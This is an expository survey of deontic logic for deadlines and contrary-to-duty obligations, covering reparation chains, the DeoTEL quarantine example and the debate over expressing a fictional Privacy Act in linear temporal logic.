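Many duties leave the agent some time to act. In *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (2004), Jan Broersen, Frank Dignum, Virginia Dignum and John-Jules Meyer define an obligation to achieve p before a deadline δ by what would violate it. On every history that is still open, if δ arrives and p has not yet been true, there is a violation at that point. With E for "on some open history", one can write this as

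O(p before δ) = ¬E(¬p U (¬p ∧ δ ∧ ¬V))

In other words, every open history on which p stays false up to and including the deadline contains a violation. Suppose p is paying a fine and δ is the end of the month. A borrower who pays on the tenth has met the obligation, and one who still hasn't paid on the twentieth has not yet violated it. V becomes true only when δ arrives without a payment.

The definition awkwardly makes the formula true whenever p is bound to happen before δ, even if no one required p, because no open history then contains a missed deadline. For example, if the sun is certain to rise before the end of the month, the definition makes it obligatory that the sun rise by then.

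It also only partly settles what the borrower owes after missing the deadline. If δ is a single date, it never occurs again, so no later failure to pay makes V true and the duty has no further force. If δ stands for the end of any month, the formula above requires a new violation at each month's end until the borrower pays. Neither outcome fits every norm. An unpaid debt normally remains due after its date, whereas a student who misses an exam doesn't have to keep trying to sit it.

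Systems that directly address whether obligations persist choose different defaults. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, use a logic in which actions transform one situation into the next. Unlocking a door, for instance, creates an obligation to get it locked again. An obligation carries over to every later situation unless something explicitly stops it. This suits debts, but an obligation tied to a single occasion then needs a rule to end it. Rong and Ding build in no principle of persistence, so a borrower's obligation to pay interest every year until the loan is repaid has to be written out as a formula with "until".

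### Quarantine rules in DeoTEL

In *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) combine LTL's operators with answer-set programming, in which a programmer writes if-then rules and a solver looks for sets of facts that the rules support. The rules can include defaults, which hold unless there is evidence against them. Their logic, DeoTEL, uses F for "forbidden" rather than for LTL's "eventually".

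DeoTEL weakens axiom D to let a state contain both O p and F p, provided that the state also contains the fact that p is true or that p is false. One of the two norms has then already been violated. If the state leaves p undetermined, the conflict is still a contradiction. The logic therefore allows contradictory demands in the record of what an agent did, but not while the agent is deciding what to do.

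Soldà and colleagues apply this to the gentle murder puzzle by adding a rule that derives an obligation to kill from an obligation to kill gently. If the agent kills at the second step, that step contains both O(kill) and F(kill), and the program still has a solution. This handles a case that dates alone do not, but it requires accepting the conclusion that makes the case a puzzle, that the murderer ought to kill. A designer who finds this unacceptable can leave out the added rule, since DeoTEL derives the obligation to kill only from that rule.

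A punctual obligation requires something at once, a maintenance obligation requires it at every step until a deadline, and an achievement obligation requires it at least once before a deadline. DeoTEL represents the last two with a "repeater", a special atom that produces a formula at the current step and then copies itself to the next. The repeater stops when a given condition is met or another rule cancels it.

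For maintenance, the repeater produces O p at every step up to the deadline. For achievement, it produces "if p is true or the deadline has arrived, then O p". An achievement obligation therefore produces a punctual obligation only once, when the agent either fulfils it or misses the last chance to do so, which makes violations countable. If O applied to whole temporal formulas, an obligation to pay by January would imply obligations to pay by February, March and every later date, and one payment would fulfil them all.

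Soldà and colleagues rewrite Chisholm's set as rules for a pandemic. They also add a fine:

- **A:** After a positive test, you must stay in quarantine until you test negative.
- **B:** If you test positive while in quarantine, you must report your quarantine before you test negative.
- **C:** While you are violating the obligation to quarantine, you must not report that you are in quarantine.
- **D:** If you violate the obligation to quarantine, you must pay a fine by the end of the month.

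A is the primary obligation, and C and D are contrary-to-duty obligations. C applies at the moment of the violation, and D allows time afterwards. Suppose someone tests positive at home on day 1, goes out on day 2, and tests negative on day 3 while still out, without having reported.

| Day | What happens | What the rules yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive test, in quarantine | Quarantine is obligatory and the person complies. The period for reporting begins. |
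| 2 | Out of quarantine | The person violates A. Reporting is forbidden, and the period for paying the fine begins. |
| 3 | Negative test, still out, no report | The person violates A again. Reporting is both obligatory under B and forbidden under C. |
| 4 | – | A and B no longer apply. The fine is still outstanding. |

On day 3 the conflict does not make the program inconsistent, because the person is recorded as not having reported, which violates B and complies with C. The maintenance obligation continues after its first violation, so day 3 adds a second, but the obligation ends at the deadline. The achievement obligation also ends then, even if the person has not fulfilled it. Any duty to make up for a missed report would need its own rule, as the fine for leaving quarantine does.

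Deciding whether an arbitrary DeoTEL theory has a solution is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the theory. Soldà and colleagues also identify a restricted class of programs that covers all their examples and planning problems with obligations as goals. Deciding whether a program in this class has a solution is PSPACE-complete, so the memory grows only polynomially, and the program can be translated into LTL with only a polynomial increase in size. The translation replaces "quarantine is obligatory" with an ordinary atom and adds formulas that specify when that atom is true. The computation can then be done in LTL, but only because the atom already stands for an obligation, much as v₁ stands for a violation. The general logic can also be translated into a form that the existing solver telingo can process, although in 2025 Soldà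 and colleagues were still planning an implementation.

### Choices that settle what comes next

Rong and Ding's logic belongs to the STIT family, named after the phrase "sees to it that". The formula [i]φ means that agent i's present action guarantees φ, whatever the other agents do. Each agent also has its own obligation operator Oᵢ, so the logic can distinguish an obligation that someone apologise from an obligation that a particular agent see to it.

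Rong and Ding's axiom Oᵢφ → □Oᵢφ is important for contrary-to-duty obligations. It makes an agent's present obligations the same on every history that is still open, so what agent i ought to do now can't depend on what anyone is choosing now. Rong and Ding defend the axiom by arguing that the agent can't tell these histories apart, since they differ only in the present choice and the future.

The axiom causes no trouble when the repair comes later. If two histories are still undivided at the next step, every agent must have acted the same way on both. A present choice is therefore settled one step later, and obligations can then depend on it. In Rong and Ding's example, someone who accepts an offer for a phone has no duty to pay before accepting, but at the next step one party ought to pay and the other ought to hand over the phone. A duty to apologise after breaking a promise has the same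 form, ¬k → X Oᵢ[i]a, where k means that i keeps the promise and a means that i apologises.

However, the axiom brings back the old problem when the repair belongs to the same choice as the violation. In the gentle murder puzzle, let m mean that Smith murders and n that he murders gently, and suppose that m → Oᵢn is true on every open history. If Smith murders on at least one of them, Oᵢn is true there and, by the axiom, on all the others. He then ought to murder gently even on histories where he spares his victim, which contradicts the prohibition. Writing the norm as Oᵢ(m → n) avoids the contradiction, but this formula already follows from Oᵢ¬m.

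Rong and Ding prove that their axioms yield exactly the valid formulas and that a computer can decide whether any formula is satisfiable. Their procedure searches models whose size can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length, and its memory use has a doubly exponential upper bound. They call this bound very rough and expect that automata-based methods could improve it. The result concerns what follows from a set of norms. Rong and Ding leave open where the norms come from and why only some actions are acceptable.

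## Reparation chains: the logic of violations since 2006

Most of the logics described so far state the primary obligation in one formula and the duty that applies after its violation in another, but they do not record that the second duty is meant to repair the breach of the first. *Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) introduced the connective ⊗ to express this link. In a ⊗ b, b is the reparation for violating a. In the longer chain a ⊗ b ⊗ c, a is obligatory, b becomes obligatory if the agent violates a, and c becomes obligatory if the agent also violates b.

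A chain resembles the disjunction "a or b", since doing either one satisfies it, but b is acceptable only as a second best. Governatori and Rotolo therefore treat a contrary-to-duty obligation as a special kind of exception, modelled on a law that tells people to do something or face a sanction. The primary obligation stays in force and counts as violated, whereas an ordinary exception would cancel it.

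### Merging norms into a chain

The 2006 system writes a norm as Γ ⊢ a, meaning that a is obligatory in circumstances Γ. In its simplest form, the main rule, ⊗-introduction, is:

From Γ ⊢ a and Δ, ¬a ⊢ b, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ a ⊗ b.

If the condition of one norm includes the violation of another, the two merge. Suppose a library has three rules:

1. ⊢ r: borrowers must return books on time.
2. ¬r ⊢ f: a borrower who is late must pay a fine.
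3. ¬r, ¬f ⊢ s: a borrower who is late and doesn't pay must surrender their library card.

Rules 1 and 2 give r ⊗ f, and adding rule 3 gives r ⊗ f ⊗ s. A situation is ideal if the first element of the chain is true, sub-ideal if the first is false but a later one is true, and non-ideal if they are all false.

| What the borrower does | Obligations in force | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the book on time | r | Ideal |
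| Is late and pays the fine | r, f | Sub-ideal |
| Is late, doesn't pay, surrenders the card | r, f, s | Sub-ideal |
| Is late and does nothing | r, f, s | Non-ideal |

The two middle rows get the same verdict, although the third involves one more violation. Governatori and Rotolo suggest adding degrees of violation to separate such cases, but leave this to later work.

Unless the rules are merged, rule 1 has no reparation, so a late borrower who pays has violated it without repairing the violation, and the situation is non-ideal. Governatori and Rotolo find this unacceptable, so they judge situations only after making every possible merge. After merging, they delete any norm whose content a chain already includes, which removes all three original rules in the library example. They delete norms last because a norm that one chain makes redundant may still be needed to build another.

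A violation can have several reparations. If a fourth rule requires late borrowers to apologise, it merges with rule 1 into a second chain, and a late borrower has to pay and apologise. If one rule requires the fine and another forbids late borrowers to pay it, a further rule, ⊗-elimination, removes both supposed reparations:

From Γ ⊢ a ⊗ b and Δ, ¬a ⊢ ¬b, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ a.

Only the duty to return the book is then left.

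Alternative reparations are harder to express. In one example, John eats a cake meant for guests, and his mother tells him to buy another or apologise. The 2006 language has no "or", so it can only approximate her demand with norms that make each act a reparation for omitting the other. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Semantics for Norms and Obligations*, add the ordinary connectives, so a single element of a chain can be "buys another cake or apologises".

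In Chisholm's story, Jones's duty to go merges with his duty not to tell the neighbours he is coming if he stays at home. This gives g ⊗ ¬t, while g ⊢ t remains a separate norm. Staying at home is sub-ideal if Jones has not told the neighbours and non-ideal if he has. There is no contradiction, because the duty to tell them applies only if Jones goes.

### Compensation and damage limitation

Governatori and colleagues use the term "compensatory obligations" for the subclass of contrary-to-duty obligations whose fulfillment makes up for the violation. Paying a library fine, for example, makes up for returning a book late and restores the borrower to good standing. The duty to kill gently if one kills is not compensatory, because killing gently only limits the harm and the killer is still a murderer.

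The 2006 system can't distinguish violations that can be repaired from those that can't. Its merge rule applies whenever one norm's condition is the violation of another, so it combines "do not murder" and "if you murder, do it gently" into ¬m ⊗ n. The system therefore classifies a gentle murder as sub-ideal, just like a late return with a paid fine.

Forrester's puzzle also relies on a gentle murder being a murder, which the 2006 language can't express because it has no implication. Governatori and Rotolo suggest replacing "murder gently" in the second norm with plain "murder", which yields ¬m ⊗ m. Either ¬m or m is always true, so they treat every situation as fulfilling this chain. This avoids a contradiction, but it also means that no murder, however brutal, is worse than sub-ideal.

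The 2016 logic has no rule that merges norms automatically. A designer can state the prohibition of murder as a chain with one element and add the conditional m → O n separately. A murderer then ought to murder gently, but doing so does not compensate for the violation. For the library, the designer writes r ⊗ f. The designer therefore has to decide from the content of the norms whether a duty compensates for a violation or only limits the damage, since both kinds of duty can have the same conditional form.

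Article 20 of the EU's AI Act shows how hard that decision can be. It applies to providers who consider, or have reason to consider, that a high-risk AI system they have put on the market doesn't conform to the regulation. They must immediately take corrective action, which means bringing the system into conformity, withdrawing it, disabling it or recalling it, as appropriate. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* classifies this as a contrary-to-duty obligation whose primary obligation is to comply with the Act's requirements, and formalizes such clauses in Carmo and Jones's logic. As a reparation chain, it would read

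conform ⊗ (repair ∨ withdraw ∨ disable ∨ recall).

The corrective action looks more like compensation than a gentle murder does, because it either restores conformity or takes the system out of use. But the provision doesn't state that recalling a system excuses the provider for having sold it. If the provider remains liable for the original breach, two separate norms would represent the law better than a chain.

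The condition of the duty also doesn't quite fit a chain, because it depends on whether the provider has good reason to suspect a fault. A provider who does must act even if the system turns out to conform and there was no violation to repair. Without such a reason, the provider has no duty under this sentence, however faulty the system is. The chain can cover the cases where the suspicion is correct, but false alarms need a separate rule.

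To match Chisholm's four sentences, *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* adds that the provider of a conforming system must not take corrective action, but acknowledges that "need not" may be more accurate. A chain handles this detail well because its second element creates no obligation while the first is true, so the provider need not act.

### Exceptions and priorities

Laws have exceptions as well as penalties, so researchers often use ⊗ inside defeasible deontic logic. A theory in this logic has facts, rules and a superiority relation that ranks some rules above others. A strict rule always yields its conclusion when its conditions are true. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, yields its conclusion unless a stronger conflicting rule also applies. The subscripts O and P mark obligatory and permitted conclusions, and the conclusion of an obligation rule can be a chain.

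Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, use the logic to govern a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. Two of their rules are, in simplified notation:

- **R10:** cube ⇒_O ¬centre ⊗ exit. The cube must stay out of the centre cell, and if it is there, it must leave.
- **R4:** green ⇒_P centre. A green sign permits the cube to be in the centre cell.

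R4 ranks above R10. Without a green sign, only R10 applies, so a cube outside the centre must stay out, and a cube in the centre has violated the prohibition and must leave. With a green sign, both rules apply, and R4 is a strong permission that overrides the prohibition. Other researchers have used a theorem prover for the same logic alongside learning agents.

If the cube is in the centre under a green sign, does it still have to leave? That depends on what brings the second element of a chain into force. Governatori and colleagues consider two rules:

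- **Detachment:** from a ⊗ b and ¬a, infer O b.
- **Violation detachment:** from a ⊗ b, O a and ¬a, infer O b.

Under plain detachment, the cube would have to leave a cell it has permission to occupy, because ¬centre is false. Violation detachment also requires that the prohibition be in force, so no duty to leave arises. Governatori and colleagues see a case for each. Suppose the norm a ⊗ b is stronger than the norm ¬a ⊗ c, and the agent does a. One could argue that the weaker norm still applies and its second element, c, is now due, or that a defeated norm creates no obligations at all. The second view is more plausible for permissions, since an allowed act leaves nothing to repair. Governatori likewise defines a compensatory obligation as one that results from an actual violation, not merely from an act that would normally be a violation.

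### The merchant's chain

The merchant's two norms, O(¬d) and O(u | d), merge into ¬d ⊗ u, which means "stay out of danger, or else unload". The chain has no temporal operators, although Governatori later defined a version for traces. We can still apply it to each step separately, because the merchant must unload at the same step as the danger. If each trace gets the verdict of its worst step, the verdicts on the four traces are as follows.

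| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ideal | Ideal | Ideal | Ideal |
| Repaired | Sub-ideal | Ideal | Ideal | Sub-ideal |
| Repeated | Sub-ideal | Sub-ideal | Ideal | Sub-ideal |
| Unrepaired | Non-ideal | Ideal | Ideal | Non-ideal |

The chain distinguishes the clean trace from the repaired one, and the repaired trace from the unrepaired one. A formula that is only true or false of a trace can make just one of these distinctions. But the repaired and repeated traces get the same verdict, because the chain doesn't count how often the merchant relies on the reparation. A merchant who enters danger a hundred times and unloads each time gets the same verdict as one who does so once. A designer could count the sub-ideal steps, but would have to do so outside the logic.

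The verdicts also rank the unrepaired trace below the repeated one, an order that the two norms alone do not determine. This ranking follows from treating unloading as compensation. If unloading only limits the damage, all three traces with danger contain an uncompensated violation, and the ideal, sub-ideal and non-ideal categories no longer distinguish them.

### A semantics for chains

The 2006 paper gave rules for reasoning with ⊗ but no full semantics. Calardo, Governatori and Rotolo (2014), in *A preference-based semantics for CTD reasoning*, supplied one using possible worlds and preferences, and proved the system sound and complete for it. The 2016 paper revised this approach, called sequence semantics.

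The logic of violations does not use the standard semantics, in which something is permitted if it is true in at least one acceptable world, because that rule would remove obligations whose violation can be compensated. For example, returning a book late and paying the fine is legal, so it happens in some acceptable world. Returning books late would therefore be permitted, and there would be no obligation to return them on time. Without that obligation, there would be no violation for the fine to compensate.

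Sequence semantics avoids this by attaching two collections to each world. The first represents norms and contains sequences of sets of worlds. The chain r ⊗ f is true at a world if its collection of norms contains the set of worlds where r is true followed by the set where f is true, as a sequence. The second represents obligations, and O r is true if it contains the set of worlds where r is true. Further conditions connect the two collections; for example, the first member of every sequence must also be in the collection of obligations. An obligation therefore requires a norm that generates it, and a legal situation in which r is false doesn't remove the obligation to do r.

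The basic logic also has no rule for combining obligations. A late borrower is subject to both O r and O f, but O(r ∧ f) doesn't follow, so the logic avoids the pragmatic oddity of a single duty to return the book on time and pay for being late.

However, the preference in this semantics is just the order of a sequence. Unlike Lewis's ranking of worlds, it doesn't explain why paying a fine is second best to returning on time. The norm r ⊗ f is in the model because someone stipulated it, as a legislator might.

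### Can ordinary obligations replace chains?

Lang (2020), in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, showed that for many purposes ⊗ is unnecessary. Lang translates a ⊗ b ⊗ c into a formula that uses only O and the ordinary connectives:

O a ∧ (¬a → O b) ∧ ((¬a ∧ ¬b) → O c)

Suppose a rule forbids parking downtown at the weekend and fines anyone who does. With w for the weekend, p for parking downtown and f for paying the fine, the chain version is w → (¬p ⊗ f), and the translation is equivalent to w → (O ¬p ∧ (p → O f)). Given w and p, both yield O f. Lang proves that replacing chains with their translations never changes which obligations follow, as long as chains appear only among the assumptions. Existing tools for modal logic can therefore determine which obligations follow. In the basic system, deciding whether a formula of this kind is valid is coNP-complete, like checking whether a propositional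 formula is a tautology.

The theorem concerns obligations, and the translation omits compensation, so a chain for a library fine and a chain for a gentle murder translate into formulas of the same form. This is enough for an agent that only needs to know its present duties, but judging whether its behaviour was lawful also requires a record of which duties compensate for which violations. Using ⊗ is one way to keep that record.

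Lang also criticizes the lack of agreed axioms, since the published systems differ and none has emerged as the best. The theorem doesn't cover the 2014 system, because that system treats a ⊗ ¬a as always true and the translation of a ⊗ ¬a isn't. In the basic system that Lang studies, a ⊗ ¬a and a ⊗ ¬a ⊗ b create the same obligations, because nobody can violate both a and ¬a, so b never comes into force. Yet the system can't derive the longer chain from the shorter one. No translation using only O can therefore be fully equivalent to ⊗ in that system, but this hardly supports the operator if the extra meaning consists of distinctions that don't affect anyone's duties.

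Stronger axioms remove the discrepancy. If the logic has detachment, a merge rule and the principle that whatever is obligatory is also a one-element chain, every chain is equivalent to its translation and ⊗ is only an abbreviation. Anyone who accepts the first two and wants ⊗ to be more than an abbreviation must reject the third. Rejecting it may be awkward for Governatori and colleagues, who hold that every obligation needs a norm to generate it. They could reply that r ⊗ f generates the duty to pay without a separate norm requiring payment. But one of their optional axioms, which Lang's basic system includes, turns the rest of a chain into a norm of its own once the first element is false. For a late borrower, that norm is the requirement to pay.

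## The argument that linear temporal logic cannot express norms, 2014 to 2018

Reparation chains and the formulas Lang replaced them with both belong to deontic logic. Many engineers would rather write norms directly in LTL, because they already have model checkers for it, which are programs that test whether every trace a system can produce satisfies a formula. Governatori suggests that the success of model checkers in industry explains why, in the decade before 2014, researchers working on multi-agent systems and business processes went back to temporal logic for norms. They wrote norms as temporal formulas and counted an agent or a process as compliant if its behaviour was consistent with those formulas.

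Governatori objected that nobody had checked whether LTL formulas represent obligations and prohibitions correctly. His counterexample is a short statute and a trace that satisfies the statute's LTL translation but violates the statute itself. In *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (2016), Alechina, Dastani and Logan replied that the translation was at fault. They repeated this in a survey article for the *Journal of Applied Logics* special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), because other researchers were citing Governatori's paper as an argument against using temporal logic for norms at all.

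### The Privacy Act

The statute is a fictional Privacy Act, which Governatori based on Australian privacy law. It has three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden, unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

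The Act defines personal and medical information so that nothing counts as both. Suppose a company without a court order collects some of each at the same time, then realises it had no right to the personal information and destroys it unread. Section 2 excuses the company for collecting the personal information but doesn't make the collection permitted, since a permitted collection would need no excuse. The exception in section 3 therefore doesn't apply, and the company collected the medical information illegally.

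Let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it unread, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. Governatori gives the Act this logical form:

- **L1:** A is forbidden. If A is forbidden and A happens, B is obligatory.
- **L2:** If C, then A is permitted.
- **L3:** D is forbidden.
- **L4:** If A is permitted, then D is permitted.

The duty in L1 to destroy the information depends on the prohibition as well as on the act. If A alone triggered this duty, an agency acting on a court order would have to destroy the information it had a mandate to collect. The permissions in L2 and L4 are strong permissions, which make exceptions to the prohibitions in L1 and L3.

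Governatori sorts the possible situations as follows.

| Situation | Status under the Act |
|---|---|
| C | Compliant |
| ¬C, ¬A, ¬D | Compliant |
| ¬C, A, B | Weakly compliant, because B compensates for the violation |
| ¬C, A, ¬B | Not compliant |
| ¬C, D | Not compliant |

A situation can match more than one row. The company's conduct matches both "¬C, A, B" and "¬C, D", so it has made amends for the personal information but is still in breach over the medical information.

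Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including corporate lawyers, high court judges and law professors. They all agreed without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal. He calls this a "pseudo empirical" validation and adds that only a court, or another body with the authority to interpret such an act, could settle the matter. The poll supports his reading of the Act, which Alechina and colleagues also accept. They disagree with him only about whether LTL can express it.

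### The first translation

To put the Act into LTL, Governatori needs temporal counterparts for "forbidden" and "permitted". A prohibition must be obeyed at every moment while it is in force, so he writes "A is forbidden" as G ¬A. Deontic logics usually define "A is permitted" as the absence of a prohibition, ¬O(¬A). Replacing O with G gives ¬G ¬A, which is equivalent to F A, so "A is permitted" becomes "A eventually happens".

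The analogy is neat in one respect. Axiom D, in the form "whatever is obligatory is permitted", becomes G p → F p, which is true on every trace. But F is also the natural way to write an achievement obligation, since something that must happen at least once must eventually happen. Governatori notices this difficulty and sets it aside for the moment. With these counterparts, the Act becomes:

1. G ¬A, and (G ¬A ∧ A) → G B
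2. C → F A
3. G ¬D
4. F A → F D

The translation fails even if medical information is ignored. "Always" includes the present moment, so G ¬A and A can never be true together. The conditional in formula 1 is therefore true on every trace, whether or not anyone destroys the information, and the duty to destroy it never arises. A prohibition still applies after someone breaks it, but G ¬A is false on a trace where A happens.

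Court orders cause a separate contradiction. If C is true, formula 2 yields F A, which contradicts G ¬A. Formula 4 then yields F D, which contradicts G ¬D. The formulas therefore rule out every trace that starts with a court order, although the Act treats all conduct under a court order as compliant. Formula 1 also uses G B where the Act requires only one act of destruction, but Governatori was already using F for permission.

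### A temporal version of ⊗

Governatori repairs the exceptions by restricting each prohibition to cases where the condition for its exception is false. A court order (C) permits A, so he changes G ¬A to ¬C → G ¬A. In formula 4, D is permitted if F A holds, so he changes G ¬D to ¬F A → G ¬D, which is equivalent to G ¬A → G ¬D.

For the compensation, he adapts the connective ⊗ from the logic of violations to traces. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if either of these conditions is met:

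- φ is true now and at every later step.
- φ is false at some step, and ψ is true at that step or a later one.

As Alechina and colleagues point out, this makes φ ⊗ ψ equivalent to the ordinary LTL formula

G φ ∨ F(¬φ ∧ F ψ).

The temporal ⊗ is therefore an abbreviation and adds nothing to what LTL can express. It also loses the original connective's distinction between ideal and sub-ideal situations, because traces with no violation and traces with a compensated violation both satisfy it.

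The final translation consists of four formulas:

- **N1:** ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- **N2:** C → F A
- **N3:** G ¬A → G ¬D
- **N4:** F A → F D

Governatori counts a system as compliant if these formulas are true of it.

### An illegal trace that satisfies the formulas

The company's conduct gives a simple trace. There is no court order at any step. At step 1 the company collects both kinds of information, so A and D are true. At step 2 it destroys the personal information, so B is true. Nothing relevant happens afterwards. At step 1, the four formulas come out as follows:

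1. N1 is true. Its condition ¬C is true, and so is ¬A ⊗ B, because the violation at step 1 is followed by B at step 2.
2. N2 is true because its condition C is false.
3. N3 is true because its condition G ¬A is false. The company collected personal information at step 1.
4. N4 is true because both A and D happen at step 1, which makes F A and F D true.

The formulas are also true at every later step. From step 2 onwards neither A nor D happens, so G ¬A and G ¬D are true and F A is false. The formula ¬A ⊗ B is true because there are no further violations. Under N1–N4, the company has complied with the Act even though it collected medical information illegally.

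The error comes from writing "A is permitted" as "A eventually happens". Section 3 forbids collecting medical information unless the company may collect personal information, but N3 forbids it only if the company never collects personal information. Because the company breaks section 1 by collecting personal information, G ¬A is false, and N3 does not forbid collecting medical information. If the company had collected only medical information, N3 would have been false.

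Governatori traces the paradox to an account of permission that standard deontic logic also uses, in which an act is permitted if it occurs in at least one acceptable world. Under this account, a compensated violation counts as permitted, a problem that sequence semantics avoids. He conjectures that every logic with this account has a version of the paradox. The example is therefore weaker evidence against LTL in particular, because many deontic logics share the account.

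*No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) made a similar argument about software that checks business processes against regulations. It described an example, inspired by real norms, where LTL gives a result that conflicts with the legal understanding of those norms. But such a counterexample refutes only the formulas it uses, and showing that LTL can't express a norm requires ruling out every possible formula.

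### Describing traces instead of translating "obligatory"

Alechina and colleagues do not look for an LTL counterpart to "forbidden" or "permitted". They ask which traces comply with the Act and describe those traces directly. Their formulas are:

- **Fully compliant:** G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D))
- **Weakly compliant:** F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
- **Violating:** F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

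On a fully compliant trace, nobody collects personal or medical information without a court order. On a weakly compliant trace, someone collects personal information without a court order at least once, the information is destroyed after each such collection, and nobody collects medical information without a court order. On a violating trace, someone without a court order collects either medical information or personal information that is never destroyed.

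Every trace satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. On a trace that isn't violating, nobody collects medical information without a court order, and B follows every illegal collection of personal information. The trace is weakly compliant if it contains at least one illegal collection of personal information and fully compliant if it contains none.

G(¬C → ¬D) is the part that matters for the paradox, because it makes the ban on collecting medical information depend on the court order. The company collects medical information at step 1 without a court order, so this part is false and the trace is not weakly compliant. The trace instead satisfies the formula for violating traces, as the lawyers would expect. Destroying the personal information doesn't change the result, because B doesn't appear in G(¬C → ¬D).

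Six simple traces show how the two sets of formulas compare. "Order" means there is a court order at every step, and "no order" means there never is one.

| Trace | Status under the Act | N1–N4 | Formulas of Alechina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order, no collection | Compliant | All true | Fully compliant |
| No order, A, then B | Weakly compliant | N4 false | Weakly compliant |
| No order, A and D, then B | Not compliant | All true | Violating |
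| No order, A, never B | Not compliant | N1 and N4 false | Violating |
| No order, D only | Not compliant | N3 false | Violating |
| Order, no collection | Compliant | N2 false | Fully compliant |

N1–N4 give the wrong result for three of the six traces. They accept the company's illegal trace, and they reject one where a company collects personal information illegally and then destroys it, which is the case section 2 was written to excuse. They reject the second trace because N3 and N4 together make F A and F D equivalent, so anyone who collects personal information must also collect medical information at some point. Governatori mentions the equivalence in a footnote and calls it harmless for his purpose. N2 causes the error in the last row by turning permission to collect personal information into a requirement.

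N1 has a fault that doesn't show up on these traces, because whether the agency has a court order never changes on them. Suppose an agency has no court order on Monday, obtains one on Tuesday, and then collects personal information and keeps it. The agency has acted legally. But on Monday ¬C is true, and ¬A ⊗ B is false because the agency later collects information that it never destroys, so N1 is false. Alechina and colleagues avoid this by checking for a court order at the step when the information is collected.

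Their method also works for the merchant in the forest. Adapting their formulas to the two norms in that example gives G ¬d for full compliance, F d ∧ G(d → u) for weak compliance and F(d ∧ ¬u) for a violation. These formulas sort the four traces into the same three groups as the reparation chain did, so they don't separate the repaired trace from the repeated one either. LTL also doesn't rank the three groups. The survey article suggests that weak compliance would deserve a small sanction, but its size has to be set outside the logic.

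### Deadlines and chains of duties

The formulas take over some imprecision from Governatori's version of the Act. Section 2 requires the company to destroy the information before accessing it, and B packs both conditions into one atom. Alechina and colleagues would prefer

¬read U destroyed,

which means that nobody reads the information before its destruction. They also note that a real law would set a time limit. With F B, the company may wait as long as it likes. If it had to destroy the information at the next step, X B would replace F B.

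The time limit matters when monitoring a running system. The survey article in the *Journal of Applied Logics* describes a method with three possible verdicts on the trace so far. The trace satisfies a norm if every continuation would satisfy it, violates the norm if no continuation would, and is otherwise inconclusive. A company that collects medical information without a court order violates the Act immediately. But if it collects only personal information and never destroys it, the verdict stays inconclusive, because the company could still destroy it at the next step. With X B, the monitor detects the violation one step after the collection.

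The article also gives a general format for norms with deadlines. A conditional obligation consists of a condition that brings it into force, a required state, a deadline and a sanction. The agent violates the obligation if the deadline arrives before the required state does. Alechina and colleagues express this violation in LTL with operators for the past, which make such formulas easier to write but don't increase the logic's expressive power.

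This format could represent a chain of contrary-to-duty obligations, because the sanction is an atom that becomes true when the violation occurs. In one of the article's examples, a customer has 7 days to pay an invoice. A customer who misses this deadline must pay with 5 per cent interest within 15 days, and one who misses that deadline too must pay with 10 per cent interest within a month. A designer could make the sanction atom for each missed deadline the condition of the next obligation. The atoms would then work like the violation atoms v₁ and v₂ in the merchant example. The article gives compensation formulas only for the Privacy Act.

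### Reasoning done before the formula

Governatori had already responded to this approach in the conclusion of his paper. He concedes that his example refutes only one formalisation and doesn't show that LTL cannot represent the Act. He writes that one could list all the paths through a system that don't breach the norms and build a specification from them. But he considers this "ex post" analysis useless, because people would first have to work out which norms are in force at each point and which paths violate them, and because a system will always pass a check against a specification derived from it.

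The worry about uninformative checks doesn't apply to the formulas of Alechina and colleagues, who derived them from the text of the Act without reference to any particular system. A system can therefore fail the test, and the trace in Governatori's own paper does fail it.

The point about prior reasoning is harder to answer. Section 3 of the Act makes the ban on collecting medical information depend on whether the collector is *permitted* to collect personal information, but the LTL formula makes it depend on whether there is a court order. Someone had to work out that a court order is the only thing that gives this permission, and that destroying the information doesn't. That reasoning was done outside LTL, and it is the reasoning the paradox is about.

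The difference would matter if the law changed. Suppose a new section permits collecting personal information with the person's consent, K. In the logical form of the Act, one adds "if K, then A is permitted", and L4 automatically extends the permission to medical information. In the LTL version, someone has to replace C with C ∨ K everywhere it occurs in the conditions for both personal and medical information. This is easy with three short formulas, but in a long statute with exceptions to exceptions, someone could easily miss an occurrence. A model checker wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it only compares the system with the formulas it is given.

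A designer can reduce this problem by adding an atom p for "collecting personal information is permitted", though neither side proposes this. The formulas would be G(p ↔ C) and G(¬p → ¬D), and the amendment would change only the definition of p. Breaking section 1 wouldn't make p true, so the paradox wouldn't return. However, the definition must list everything that gives permission, and the designer has to revise it whenever the law adds a ground or an exception.

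Such an atom also bears on Governatori's defence of his translation. He agrees that using F for permission is open to objection, but argues that it is the natural choice if permission is the absence of a prohibition, and that without it LTL has no permissions. He considers the lack of permissions a serious defect because permissions often determine which obligations are in force. LTL has no operator for permission, but checking whether a trace complies with the Act only requires knowing when each prohibition applies, and an atom or a condition such as C can express that. Governatori's own repair does this for section 1 by including ¬C in the condition of N1. This covers the exception for court orders, so N2 adds only the mistaken requirement to collect information.

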